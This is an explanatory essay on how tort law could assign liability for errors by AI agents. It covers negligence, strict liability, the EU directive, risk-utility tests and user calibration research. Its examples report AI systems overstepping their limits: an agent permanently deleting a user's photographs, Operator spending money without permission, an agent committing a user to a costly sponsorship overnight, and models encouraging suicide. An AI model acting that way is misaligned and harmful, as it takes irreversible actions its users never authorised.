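A court could also describe an airbag's purpose as protecting the passenger, and then every injury in a crash would be a malfunction. So the size of the tax depends partly on how broadly judges describe what the maker intended, and they don't have to choose the broadest description.

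### Geistfeld's remedy

Geistfeld would return to what the article presents as the original meaning of section 402A. On this reading, which builds on work by Michael Green, strict liability rests on a tort-law warranty that covers malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations. The warranty applies even if the victim has no contract with the maker, and the maker can't disclaim it.

A court would then ask whether the guardrail performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who received an adequate warning about a danger don't expect the maker to eliminate it, so a single harmful act would not automatically be a malfunction. In the example above, a maker that had properly warned users would no longer pay for the one loss its guardrail failed to prevent.

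This removes the tax, but the new standard is hard to apply to a single act. If informed consumers expect a guardrail to miss one dangerous command in 1,000, a single miss could come from a guardrail that meets this standard or from one that misses one in ten. To tell which, the victim would need data on how the guardrail performed for everyone else, and the maker has that data. Geistfeld's test would therefore lead courts to examine the whole record, except for failures that consumers don't expect at all.

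Under this remedy, a lot also depends on warnings, and lawyers disagree about how far a warning should lower the standard. Bystanders are another difficulty, because they have no expectations of a product they never chose. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 case in which a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a manufacturer whose fertiliser a criminal had turned into a bomb. The victim could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same logic, someone whose medical records an agent emailed to a stranger might lose a claim because the agent's users knew it sometimes did this.

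### Behavioural malfunction

Ramakrishnan would let some single acts by a model support a negligence claim. These acts, which Ramakrishnan calls behavioural malfunctions, either would be serious crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them, or violate a clear safety expectation. Examples include encouraging a user to die by suicide and confirming a psychotic user's belief that relatives are plotting murder.

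The injured person would still have to prove what the model did and that it caused the injury. But they wouldn't need further evidence that the developer was careless, because the jury could infer this from the malfunction. The developer could reply with evidence that it took reasonable care. In a stronger version of the rule, the developer would lose unless it proved this.

The idea comes from *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the passer-by doesn't have to show who dropped it. Casey's *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2020) applies the principle to robots and argues that victims can prove fault through circumstantial evidence, without identifying a faulty line of code. This partly answers the scholars who want strict liability because AI is opaque. It would also help people who can't find an expert witness. Ramakrishnan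 notes that many independent specialists used to work at the big AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

Ramakrishnan thinks that a model encouraging a suicide is strong evidence that its developer was careless. The developer probably either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed the tendency, or knew about the tendency and released the model anyway.

The inference is weaker for very rare errors, because a developer could test carefully and still miss an error that happens once in ten million conversations. But if a type of failure is already well known in the industry, such as encouraging suicide, the developer should at least have looked for it and added protection against it.

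Deleting a file the user told the agent to keep would probably count as a behavioural malfunction, because the instruction makes the expectation clear. Misreading 154 pounds as 154 kilograms probably wouldn't, because it is more like an ordinary slip than a crime, and people have no clear idea how often software makes such slips.

### When strict liability gives worse incentives

Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for behavioural malfunctions, because it would guarantee compensation more fully and, in most cases, give developers stronger reasons to be careful. The main exception is harm so large that the developer could not pay for it. A company can lose no more than everything it has, so it has little reason to make a huge disaster smaller or much less likely.

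In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses between three safety programmes, given a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. The table shows the cost of each programme plus the expected loss, in millions of dollars, assuming the developer is strictly liable and can lose only its $5 billion.

| Safety programme | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Total expected cost to the developer | Total expected cost to society |
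|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is much better for society. A negligence rule can improve on this, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes no damages. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million in total with that programme, compared with $60 million with the basic one.

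But if the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger programmes, but on these figures the incentive is large enough only for the advanced one.

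None of this applies to a lost folder, which any large maker can afford to pay for. For harms of that size, strict liability gives the maker a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including those no judge would think to ask about. It also gives the maker a reason to stop offering the agent for tasks where the expected damage is greater than the value of the work.

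Ramakrishnan also objects to broad strict liability because a model can benefit many people who never pay its developer. If the developer pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit, it may withhold useful abilities. This objection is much weaker if strict liability covers only egregious malfunctions, since hardly anyone benefits from a model that encourages suicide.

### Judging average performance

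Among European scholars, Gerhard Wagner and Ruth Janal proposed judging an AI system by its average performance, and Miriam Buiten examined whether this would give makers and users the right incentives.

An argument for judging the agent's whole record is that the tendency that led it to destroy the photographs, such as a readiness to act without asking, also saved people time in the runs that went well. Reducing that tendency might cause other errors or make the agent less useful. A court that looks only at the run that went wrong would miss both the benefits of the tendency and the drawbacks of reducing it.

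Averages also allow a fair comparison with people. Suppose human assistants wrongly destroy files in one job in 10,000 and an agent does so in one in 100,000. The assistants usually pay for the damage only if they were careless. If the agent's maker has to pay every time, the agent's price includes the cost of its errors, but an assistant's price mostly doesn't. Some people may then choose the assistant because it is cheaper, even though it is ten times as likely to destroy their files. Buiten similarly warns that liability could slow the adoption of AI systems if it makes them more expensive than the alternatives.

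Buiten argues that liability should follow control over the risk. Makers control how they design and test a system, while users decide whether to use it and how closely to supervise it. If the maker pays for all the harm, users have less reason to keep backups. This argument is weaker when the agent is highly autonomous, because the point of using such an agent is to avoid supervising it.

Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, among others, has questioned whether the usual test of defectiveness works for AI. If courts judge average performance, they need something to compare it with. Comparing AI with people is difficult because they make different mistakes. Buiten notes that medical AI tends to raise more false alarms than physicians but miss fewer cases, so the comparison depends on how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to frighten a healthy patient. If courts compared each agent with the best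 one available, every agent but one would be defective, which the EU directive doesn't allow.

An average can also hide a serious problem. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in one of every 1,000 folders it tidies, but tidying folders is only 1% of its tasks and the rest are email summaries, where it can't delete anything. Its overall rate of wrongful deletion is then one in 100,000 tasks. The maker could lower that rate further by adding harmless tasks, without making anyone's files safer.

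Judging the whole record would also require victims to obtain and interpret the data, and the patients in *Gee* lost because they could not prove their statistical case. Even with perfect data, a good average would not compensate the people who were harmed. In *A v National Blood Authority*, the judge treated the infected bags of blood as non-standard products, so it made no difference that most bags were clean.

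### Two agents with the same expected loss

Anyone judging an agent's whole record also has to combine errors of different sizes. Imagine two agents that manage household appliances. Agent A switches off a freezer once in 1,000 tasks and spoils $50 of food. Agent B switches off the heating in winter once in a million tasks, and the pipes burst and cause $50,000 in damage. Each agent causes an average loss of $0.05 per task.

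| For a user who gives the agent ten tasks a day | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $182.50 | $182.50 |
| Chance of at least one loss in a year | 97% | 0.36% |
| Error-free tests needed to show that the rate is no higher than stated, at 95% confidence | About 3,000 | About 3 million |

There are good reasons for the law to treat the two agents differently, even though they cause the same average loss. Most households can absorb a $50 loss several times a year, but a $50,000 loss could ruin them. Economists often assume that losing half of one's wealth is equally bad at any level of wealth. On that assumption, Agent B is about twice as bad as Agent A for a household with $60,000.

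Users also learn about the two risks differently. Almost everyone who uses Agent A soon finds out that it spoils food and can decide whether it is still worth using. After ten years with Agent B, about 96% of users have never had a loss and may reasonably believe that it is perfectly safe. The consumer expectations test would therefore tend to favour Agent A, because its users know what to expect.

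A rule that makes the maker pay for every error would also affect the two agents differently. Hardly anyone sues over $50, so Agent A's maker would pay for few of its errors unless victims could sue as a group. Agent B's victims lose enough to sue, so its maker would pay for most of its errors. That might be acceptable for victims, who need compensation most when the loss is large. But Agent A's maker would have too little reason to fix a fault that costs users as much in total as Agent B's.

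The argument for paying every time is stronger for Agent B, because its maker can spread a $50,000 loss over a million tasks at five cents per task, while an uninsured household has to bear it alone. Judging the whole record seems more acceptable for Agent A, because its losses are already spread fairly evenly over its users.

### When errors fall on one group

Losses may also be uneven because an agent works worse for some people. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in one task in 100,000, and a court considers that rate acceptable. All of these errors happen to users whose file names are in a script that was rare in the training data, and these users give the agent 1% of its tasks. Their error rate is one in 1,000, a hundred times the average.

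If courts judged only the overall rate of harmful deletions, the agent would pass, and its maker could improve that rate by concentrating on the problems that affect most users. A maker that had to pay for every harmful deletion would have the same reason to prevent a loss no matter which user suffered it.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) takes the needs of a product's intended users into account, though it doesn't impose liability for discrimination alone. If the maker sells the agent to these users, a court could therefore reasonably look at their error rate separately. The maker might reply that the standard depends on the public at large, so only the overall rate matters.

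Separate error rates for each group and type of task would prevent a maker from hiding a serious problem in a good average. But a court has to stop dividing the record somewhere, because a category that contained only the woman's folder would have an error rate of 100%, and the court would again be judging a single act. A sensible limit might be the groups and tasks that the maker could have tested separately before release.

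### The EU presumption for an obvious malfunction

Under the EU directive, a single act can lead a court to presume that a product is defective. Article 10(2)(c) requires this presumption if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes, and explains that making the claimant prove a defect would be unnecessarily burdensome when the circumstances leave its existence undisputed.

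A maker in court will dispute nearly everything, so "undisputed" presumably means that there is no reasonable dispute. The example of the bottle also suggests that the event itself must reveal the failure, without a long investigation. No court has applied the provision yet, because the directive doesn't cover any products so far. For the kinds of act discussed so far, the likely results are these:

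| What the agent does | Is it an obvious malfunction? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a file that the user told it to keep | Very likely | It contradicts a plain instruction |
| Switches off the heating during a frost, unasked | Very likely | Anyone can see that this is wrong |
| Encourages a suicidal student to die | Very likely | No study aid is meant to do this |
| Deletes the only copies of photographs as "duplicates" | Probably | They had no copies, although the task allowed some deletions |
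| Prescribes 2.2 times the right dose after misreading a weight | Doubtful | Someone has to check the records to find the mistake |
| Fails to see that a student's "novel research" is a pretext | Unlikely | Even an attentive person might miss it |

Missing the pretext is a guardrail failure. For such failures, European law seems less likely to produce a perfection tax than American law as Geistfeld reads it. Under the directive, a protective product's failure to prevent damage is only one of several circumstances relevant to whether it is defective, and there is no rule that every harm a guardrail fails to prevent is an obvious malfunction.

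The claimant also has to show that the agent caused the damage. The maker may say that the woman deleted the photographs herself, and she would need the agent's record of its actions to prove otherwise. If EU or national law requires the product to keep such a record and the product can't do so, the court must presume a defect for that reason too.

Article 10(5) lets the maker rebut these presumptions but doesn't specify what evidence is enough. A bottle manufacturer could hardly succeed by showing that only one bottle in a million explodes, because the bottle that exploded was defective. An agent's maker can argue more plausibly that its product is the software, not the single run, and that software which so rarely deletes the wrong files is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. If courts accept this argument, a single act will be enough to shift the burden of proof to the maker,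 but they will decide the case on the whole record. If they reject it, the maker will have to pay for every obvious malfunction, and a good record will help it only with less obvious errors.

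## How would the risk-utility test weigh an agent's errors?

Under the risk-utility test, the maker of an agent can defend the agent's record by showing that the burden of preventing more errors would have outweighed the benefit. The woman who lost her father's photographs would therefore need to identify a precaution that the maker left out and argue that its benefit justified the burden.

This reasoning draws heavily on a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted its ropes. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew about the leak because the barge's attendant had left the day before.

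The federal judge Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the loss if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which:

B < P × L

Hand ruled that someone should have been aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. He didn't require an attendant at all times, because the danger was greater in some conditions, such as a storm or a crowded harbour, and because the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". An agent's user can't watch every step either, but it may be reasonable for the agent to call the user back before it does something permanent.

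Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the right-hand side of Hand's formula should include only the harm that the precaution prevents. If the risk is P₀ without the precaution and P₁ with it, the condition becomes B < (P₀ − P₁) × L. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) applies Hand's formula to AI systems. Its burdens include filters, human oversight and limits on an agent's ability to start other agents.

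### Wade's seven factors

In 1973 the legal scholar John Wade listed seven factors for judging a product, and some courts still give them to juries. The Colorado Supreme Court listed all seven in *Walker v. Ford Motor Co* (2017). Forrest Walker's car seat had given way backwards in a rear-end collision, and a jury had awarded nearly $3 million. The court ordered further proceedings because the jurors could have relied on consumer expectations alone, although the seat's danger was a technical question that called for weighing risks and benefits.

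For the agent that deleted the photographs, the factors would raise these questions:

| Wade's factor | Question about the agent |
|---|---|
| Usefulness to the user and the public | How much time does it save people? |
| Likelihood and seriousness of injury | How often does it delete the wrong files, and what are they worth? |
| Availability of a safer substitute | Does ordinary duplicate-finding software do the same job more safely? |
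| The maker's ability to remove the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive | Could the maker have added a recycle bin? |
| The user's ability to avoid the danger by taking care | Could she have made a backup? |
| The user's likely awareness of the danger | Did she know that deletions were permanent? |
| The maker's ability to spread the loss through prices or insurance | How much would cover for lost files add to the price? |

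The court described the list as illustrative and said that a feasible alternative design may be a further factor. The factors have no set weights, so two juries could agree on all the facts and still reach different verdicts. The last factor on the list fits awkwardly with the others because a large company can nearly always spread a loss more easily than one user can, however good its design is. A jury that gave this factor a lot of weight would make the maker pay for almost every error.

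### The rule requiring an alternative design

The Restatement (Third) makes the availability of a reasonable alternative design decisive. Under its rule, quoted in FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*, a design is defective if such an alternative could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and "the omission of the alternative design renders the product not reasonably safe".

Twerski and Henderson (2009) explain in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* that they drafted this rule by putting the essence of Hand's formula into plain words. They kept the word "negligence" out of the rule itself because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability. A court that applies the rule can therefore call a maker strictly liable while using a test of fault.

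Twerski and Henderson also argue that in the overwhelming majority of American jurisdictions, a design claim reaches the jury only if the plaintiff offers plausible proof of an alternative design. Clune counts only sixteen such jurisdictions, partly because Twerski and Henderson look at which claims reach a jury, whatever test the court says it is using. Whichever count is right, a lawyer would be unwise to sue over an agent's design without an alternative to propose.

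The alternative has to be a better version of the same kind of product. Twerski and Henderson distinguish this comparison from one that weighs the total risks of a product category against its total benefits. They write that American courts have never held a maker liable on the second basis. To win, the woman has to describe a safer agent rather than argue that nobody should sell agents with access to family photographs.

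### Five safer designs

She has several to choose from, and each has costs:

| Alternative design | Delay | False alarms | Lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking before irreversible actions | Seconds per question, or hours if the user is away | Most questions are about actions that were fine | The agent can't finish a job alone overnight |
| Narrower permissions, such as access to one folder | Time to set up and to approve exceptions | The limits also block legitimate actions | Some tasks become impossible |
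| Undo, such as a recycle bin | Almost none | None | Deleted files take up space, and files the user wanted gone survive for a while |
| Stopping when unsure | The user has to answer or finish the job | The agent leaves files it would have handled correctly | The agent does less of the difficult work |
| A different model version | It may be slower | It may refuse more often | It may be worse at other tasks |

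Undo imposes the least burden, but it works only for some actions. An agent can restore a file from a recycle bin, but it can't undo a disclosure once a stranger has read the email.

A confirmation step can fail because the agent never asks the user. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of the reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without permission, even though OpenAI had already added safeguards meant to prevent this. If the model judges which actions need approval, the confirmation step has its own error rate. Ordinary code that intercepts every payment is more dependable, but it would interrupt the user over trivial purchases unless the maker set an amount below which no approval was needed.

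The largest drawback of a safety measure can be that it makes the agent less useful. *RATION* (2026), a paper on access control for agents, reports tests in which some defences against malicious instructions sharply reduced agents' success at ordinary tasks.

The maker of an agent that stops when it is unsure has to decide how confident the agent must be before it acts. Suppose deleting a real duplicate is worth five cents to the user and deleting the wrong file costs $800. If the chance of a mistake is *q*, deleting is worthwhile only when (1 − *q*) × $0.05 is greater than *q* × $800, which means *q* must be below about one in 16,000. Even an agent that is 99.9% sure should therefore leave the file alone. This rule is useful only if the agent's confidence is accurate at such extremes, which is hard to check.

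### A worked example

Suppose an agent carries out ten million tasks a month and destroys something valuable in one of every 20,000. If each of those 500 destructive acts costs the user $800, the total harm is $400,000 a month.

The maker could have the agent ask for confirmation in the 10% of tasks that involve deleting something. Each confirmation would take about eleven seconds of a person's time, or nine cents at $30 an hour, so a million of them would cost $90,000. If this step stops 80% of the destructive acts, it prevents $320,000 of harm, so an agent without it looks defective.

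The result changes if users approve by habit. If the step then stops only 15% of the destructive acts, it prevents $60,000 of harm at a cost of $90,000, and the maker doesn't have to add it. The step breaks even if it stops 22.5% of them. A ban on deletion would prevent all $400,000 of harm, but if people value the agent's ability to delete things at $500,000 a month, the ban isn't required either.

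If a maker argues in its defense that users approve requests without reading them, a plaintiff can reply that the agent should have asked less often. Suppose the agent can identify the riskiest 1% of tasks, and half of the destructive acts happen in them. If it asked for confirmation only in those tasks, users might read the requests, and asking could stop 80% of the destructive acts there.

| Change to the agent | Destructive acts prevented | Harm prevented | Cost | Worth its cost? |
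|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation on 10% of tasks, if users read the questions | 400 | $320,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| The same step, if users approve by habit | 75 | $60,000 | $90,000 | No |
| Confirmation on the riskiest 1% of tasks | 200 | $160,000 | $9,000 | Yes |
| No deletion at all | 500 | $400,000 | $500,000 | No |

The value of one precaution also depends on the others. If the maker spends $30,000 a month on a recycle bin that recovers 90% of the lost files, only $40,000 of harm remains. The broad confirmation step would then cost $90,000 and prevent at most $32,000 of harm, so the test would no longer require it. The questions about the riskiest tasks would cost $9,000 and prevent $16,000 of harm, so they would still be worth adding.

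All these figures are invented, and a real court would have trouble estimating some of them. The photographs of the woman's father, for example, have almost no market value. If jurors counted only what the files would sell for, losses like hers would add almost nothing to the calculation, and a maker could justify leaving out all but the cheapest precautions.

### How much error remains acceptable?

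Even with the broad confirmation step and users who read the questions, the agent commits 100 destructive acts a month, or one in every 100,000 tasks. If nobody can propose another precaution that is worth its cost, these acts are residual error and the design isn't defective, so 100 people a month each bear an $800 loss.

If users approve everything by habit and no other precaution works, the acceptable rate is one in 20,000. The same model could therefore make five times as many destructive errors without being defective, only because its users were less attentive. Under the test, the acceptable rate depends on what precautions are available, and it falls as they become cheaper.

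The net benefit of allowing deletion also falls as the losses grow. If the agent has no confirmation step, a ban on deletion would be worth its cost once the average loss passed $1,000. With an effective confirmation step, that threshold would rise to $4,100, because the ban would prevent only 100 losses a month, though it would also save $90,000 a month in confirmation questions.

A victim can show that the design is defective and still not get paid, because American courts generally require proof that the alternative design would more likely than not have prevented that victim's own injury. If a confirmation step would have stopped 80% of the destructive acts, all 500 victims can say that it would probably have saved their files, including the 100 it would have missed. If it would have stopped 40%, it would still have been worth adding, but no victim could prove from that figure alone that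 it would probably have saved their files. The maker could then sell a defective design and owe nothing, unless victims had other evidence, such as records showing that they usually read the agent's questions and refused bad requests.

### Which comparison should a court use?

Comparing an agent with a careful human, as its maker would often prefer, can at most help to show how useful the agent is or whether there is a safer substitute, because a human assistant is not an alternative design for software. An agent that deletes the wrong files a tenth as often as people do is still defective if a cheap recycle bin would have prevented most of the remaining losses.

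Comparisons with people are more useful for identifying outrageous behaviour. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should extend negligence law to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. That could help someone whose agent defrauded them, but it wouldn't help a court decide how many ordinary mistakes are acceptable.

A rival agent is better evidence because it shows what makers can build. In *Walker*, Ford presented tests in which its seat outperformed those of its 1998 competitors, while Walker's experts testified that a stronger seat was technically and economically feasible. In a case about an agent, the plaintiff could cite rival agents already on sale. Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex can require approval before they run certain commands or use the network. The maker could reply that a rival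 is safer only because it does less.

Industry standards can also show what is feasible. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported cases and found that compliance with a standard almost never settles liability, and non-compliance is rarely enough by itself to establish it. They expect courts to be especially cautious with AI standards, which are appearing before engineers have settled on common practices or learned much from accidents.

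The agent's previous version may be the most convincing comparison. If an update makes wrongful deletions more common, the maker has already built the safer alternative and probably tested both versions in the same way. The maker can still argue that the old model was worse at everything else. The plaintiff might then propose keeping the new model and restoring only the old permission settings.

A safer version released later is weaker evidence because most American courts, according to Twerski and Henderson, don't hold sellers responsible for information that was unavailable at the time of sale. For an agent that runs on the maker's servers, the time of sale isn't obvious. A subscriber could argue that the maker supplies the product again every month.

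### The benchmark for driverless cars

In 2017 Geistfeld proposed a numerical standard for driverless cars. One operating system drives the whole fleet, so he would judge the system by the fleet's record and disregard the details of a particular crash. The design would count as reasonably safe if testing before sale showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. The maker would still have to warn buyers about the remaining risk and would be liable for malfunctions.

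Waymo now has the kind of data this standard requires, though it comes from cars already in service. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, making them more than five times as safe by that measure.

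This comparison works because miles measure driving in the same way for people and robotaxis, and an injury crash is a fairly clear event that often leaves a police report or an insurance claim. There are also good records of how often people crash. Analysts can compare robotaxis with human drivers in the same places, which matters because driving a mile in a city is riskier than on an empty highway.

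Agents have no equivalent. A task can mean renaming a file or doing a year's accounts. Many errors go unnoticed, and nobody has to report the ones users notice. Hardly anyone records how often human assistants delete the wrong files. In the worked example, the maker would see 500 destructive acts a month, enough to estimate the agent's rate to within about 9%. An office whose staff wrongly destroyed something in one of every 10,000 jobs would see about five cases in 50,000 jobs, and could conclude only that the expected number was probably between two and twelve.

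For a narrower benchmark, researchers could count how many irreplaceable files agents and office workers each delete when tidying the same folders. The result would apply only to tidying folders, and makers would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the model.

Even a good benchmark wouldn't settle every claim. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, despite the company's low overall injury rate, after several had entered a construction closure. Geistfeld's standard also conflicts with the Restatement (Third)'s rule about alternative designs. Geistfeld would consider a fleet twice as safe as human drivers reasonably safe even if it lacked an inexpensive fix for construction zones, but under the Restatement someone injured in such a zone could still argue that the missing fix made the design defective.

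### Proving that another design would have worked

National Law Review questions whether lawyers can apply the usual design analysis to language models at all, because nobody can trace an output to a specific piece of programming. This problem matters less when the proposed fix is a recycle bin than when it is a change in training, because a recycle bin would have saved the photographs whatever made the model delete them.

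The plaintiff's expert can test a change to the model or its instructions by running the same task many times with and without the change. One successful rerun is almost no evidence that the change helped, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. Suppose the change would reduce wrongful deletions from one in 20,000 tasks to one in 100,000. The expert would need about 300,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual level of statistical significance.

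Access to the agent's logs could greatly reduce the number of runs the expert needs. If the log shows exactly when the agent reached the scans, the expert can start every run there. If the agent deletes the scans in 1.5% of those runs and the change would reduce this to 0.3%, about 1,000 runs of each version are enough. But the expert also needs the files, the settings and the same version of the model, which the maker may have retired.

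Plaintiffs can demand some of this evidence from the maker before trial. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, expect that process to reveal test data, internal discussions about the design and early drafts of safety language. Plaintiffs could then argue that the maker could have designed the system to slow down, refer a problem to someone else or qualify its advice. If the maker kept poor logs, Yao would let the court either assume that the missing records were unfavourable to the maker or require the maker to prove its case.

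When the evidence is incomplete, the outcome could depend on who has the burden of proof. California puts it on the maker. Colorado puts it on the plaintiff, even though the Colorado Supreme Court acknowledged that makers of complex products have much better access to information about possible safety measures.

### Unavoidably unsafe products

A maker might argue that no one can make a language model agent completely safe. Comment k, another of the drafters' notes to section 402A, deals with such "unavoidably unsafe" products. Its best-known example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could have very serious side effects but protected people against a disease that is almost always fatal. Under comment k, such a product isn't defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings. Courts have applied this rule mainly to drugs and other medical products.

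The rule would be hard to apply to the deleted photographs. The vaccine's makers couldn't remove the side effects without losing the protection, but an agent can tidy a folder just as well if it moves files to a recycle bin, where they can be recovered. The misread weight in the medication schedule is a better candidate, but only if taking every reasonable precaution would not have prevented or caught the mistake.

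Even then, the rule might add little, because the plaintiff usually loses under the Restatement (Third) anyway if no reasonable alternative design exists. Comment k would help makers more in states that still use the consumer expectations test, where a product can be defective even if nobody could have designed it better.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would apply the alternative-design rule to AI across the country. To win a claim of careless design against a developer, the injured person would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that the system was not reasonably safe without that design.

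There is an exception for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable". An agent that followed every command in incoming emails might qualify. A court could also infer a defect from the circumstances if that kind of incident ordinarily results from a defect. This could help someone whose agent deleted a file it was told to keep.

The bill's definitions favour injured people. "Design" includes the choice of training data and any unexpected behaviour in the system, so a developer couldn't argue that unintended behaviour falls outside the design. "Harm" includes financial injury, so money lost when an agent pays the wrong people would count, and precautions against such payments would be easier to justify.

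The text may also let plaintiffs avoid the alternative-design rule. It applies that rule to claims of careless design, but it separately makes developers strictly liable for products in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Plaintiffs would probably try to bring strict liability claims, because the text doesn't clearly require an alternative design for those claims.

Bexis (2025), writing from the defence side, objects to the bill's broad definition of harm and to its treatment of safety regulations. Under the bill, a system that broke an applicable safety rule would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses, while compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favour. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists no roll-call votes on the bill. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

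### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao proposes a more specific standard of care for developers, based partly on the case of Sebastian Heyneman. He asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay that much and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

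Under Yao's Reasonable Agent Standard, a developer would have to build in four things:

- **Confirmation:** the agent describes any high-risk action and gets the user's approval first. High-risk actions are those that are irreversible, affect other people, involve significant money or have legal consequences.
- **Transparency:** the agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is when someone might rely on its advice.
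- **Grounding:** the agent checks during long tasks that it is still doing what the user wants.
- **Logging:** the developer keeps records of instructions, actions and approvals that nobody can alter unnoticed.

If a user makes an informed and specific choice to let the agent act without asking, that might reduce the user's compensation, but it would not excuse the developer for every serious act that follows.

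Yao's main argument for the standard is that courts could apply it more easily. Judges and juries would check whether the agent had certain features, instead of using statistics to decide whether its behaviour was reasonable. The standard would have helped Heyneman, because an agent that had to describe the sponsorship and wait for approval could not have agreed to it overnight.

The drawback is that a required feature can do little good. In the worked example, the broad confirmation step is not worth its cost if users approve by habit, but the standard would still require confirmation before every permanent deletion. A developer that complied might also appear to have taken reasonable care even if its agent kept destroying 425 people's files a month. Yao accepts that users may get used to confirmation requests and calls for experiments to test whether the requests reduce harm. A jury applying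 the risk-utility test would need the same evidence.

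## What do people believe about AI error, and how much would they accept?

A confirmation step protects only the users who read what they are confirming, and people probably read more carefully when they expect mistakes. So users' beliefs about an agent's errors affect how much harm it does. In theory, the consumer expectations test also depends on these beliefs.

User calibration is how closely users' confidence in a system matches how often it is right. Suppose a user reviews 100 of an agent's decisions about duplicate scans and says how sure she is that each one is right. She is 90% sure of 60 decisions, but only 42 of them (70%) are right. She is 60% sure of the other 40, and 22 of them (55%) are right. Her confidence is 20 percentage points too high for the first group and 5 points too high for the second. Averaging these gaps, weighted by the size of each group, gives her calibration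 error:

0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14

A user can have no calibration error and still be unable to spot mistakes. The agent in this example is right 64% of the time, so someone who said "64%" about every decision would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell which decisions to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a user is more confident in a randomly chosen right decision than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

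Calibration error is a poor measure of how well people judge the risk of rare mistakes. If an agent destroys something valuable in one task in 1,000 and its user believes the rate is one in 100,000, her calibration error is less than 0.001, even though she underestimates the risk a hundredfold.

### Confidence in a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured calibration and discrimination in 301 people in the US (UC Irvine, 2025). In the first experiment, 122 of the participants each saw a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Two of the models answered multiple-choice exam questions, and the third answered trivia questions.

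The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence. For the exam questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

| Model | Calibration error of the model | Calibration error of users | Discrimination by the model | Discrimination by users |
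|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Users mostly erred by being too confident in the models' answers. They were also only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' own probabilities helped distinguish them. People who thought they knew a subject well did no better. With GPT-3.5, their calibration error was 0.289, against 0.292 for everyone else.

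How the researchers chose the questions may explain part of the overconfidence. They wanted a full range of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than a random sample would contain. GPT-4o answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the ones in the experiment, so a participant who knew the model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the poor discrimination, which is the bigger problem for someone deciding which of an agent's actions to check.

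In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This discrimination averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

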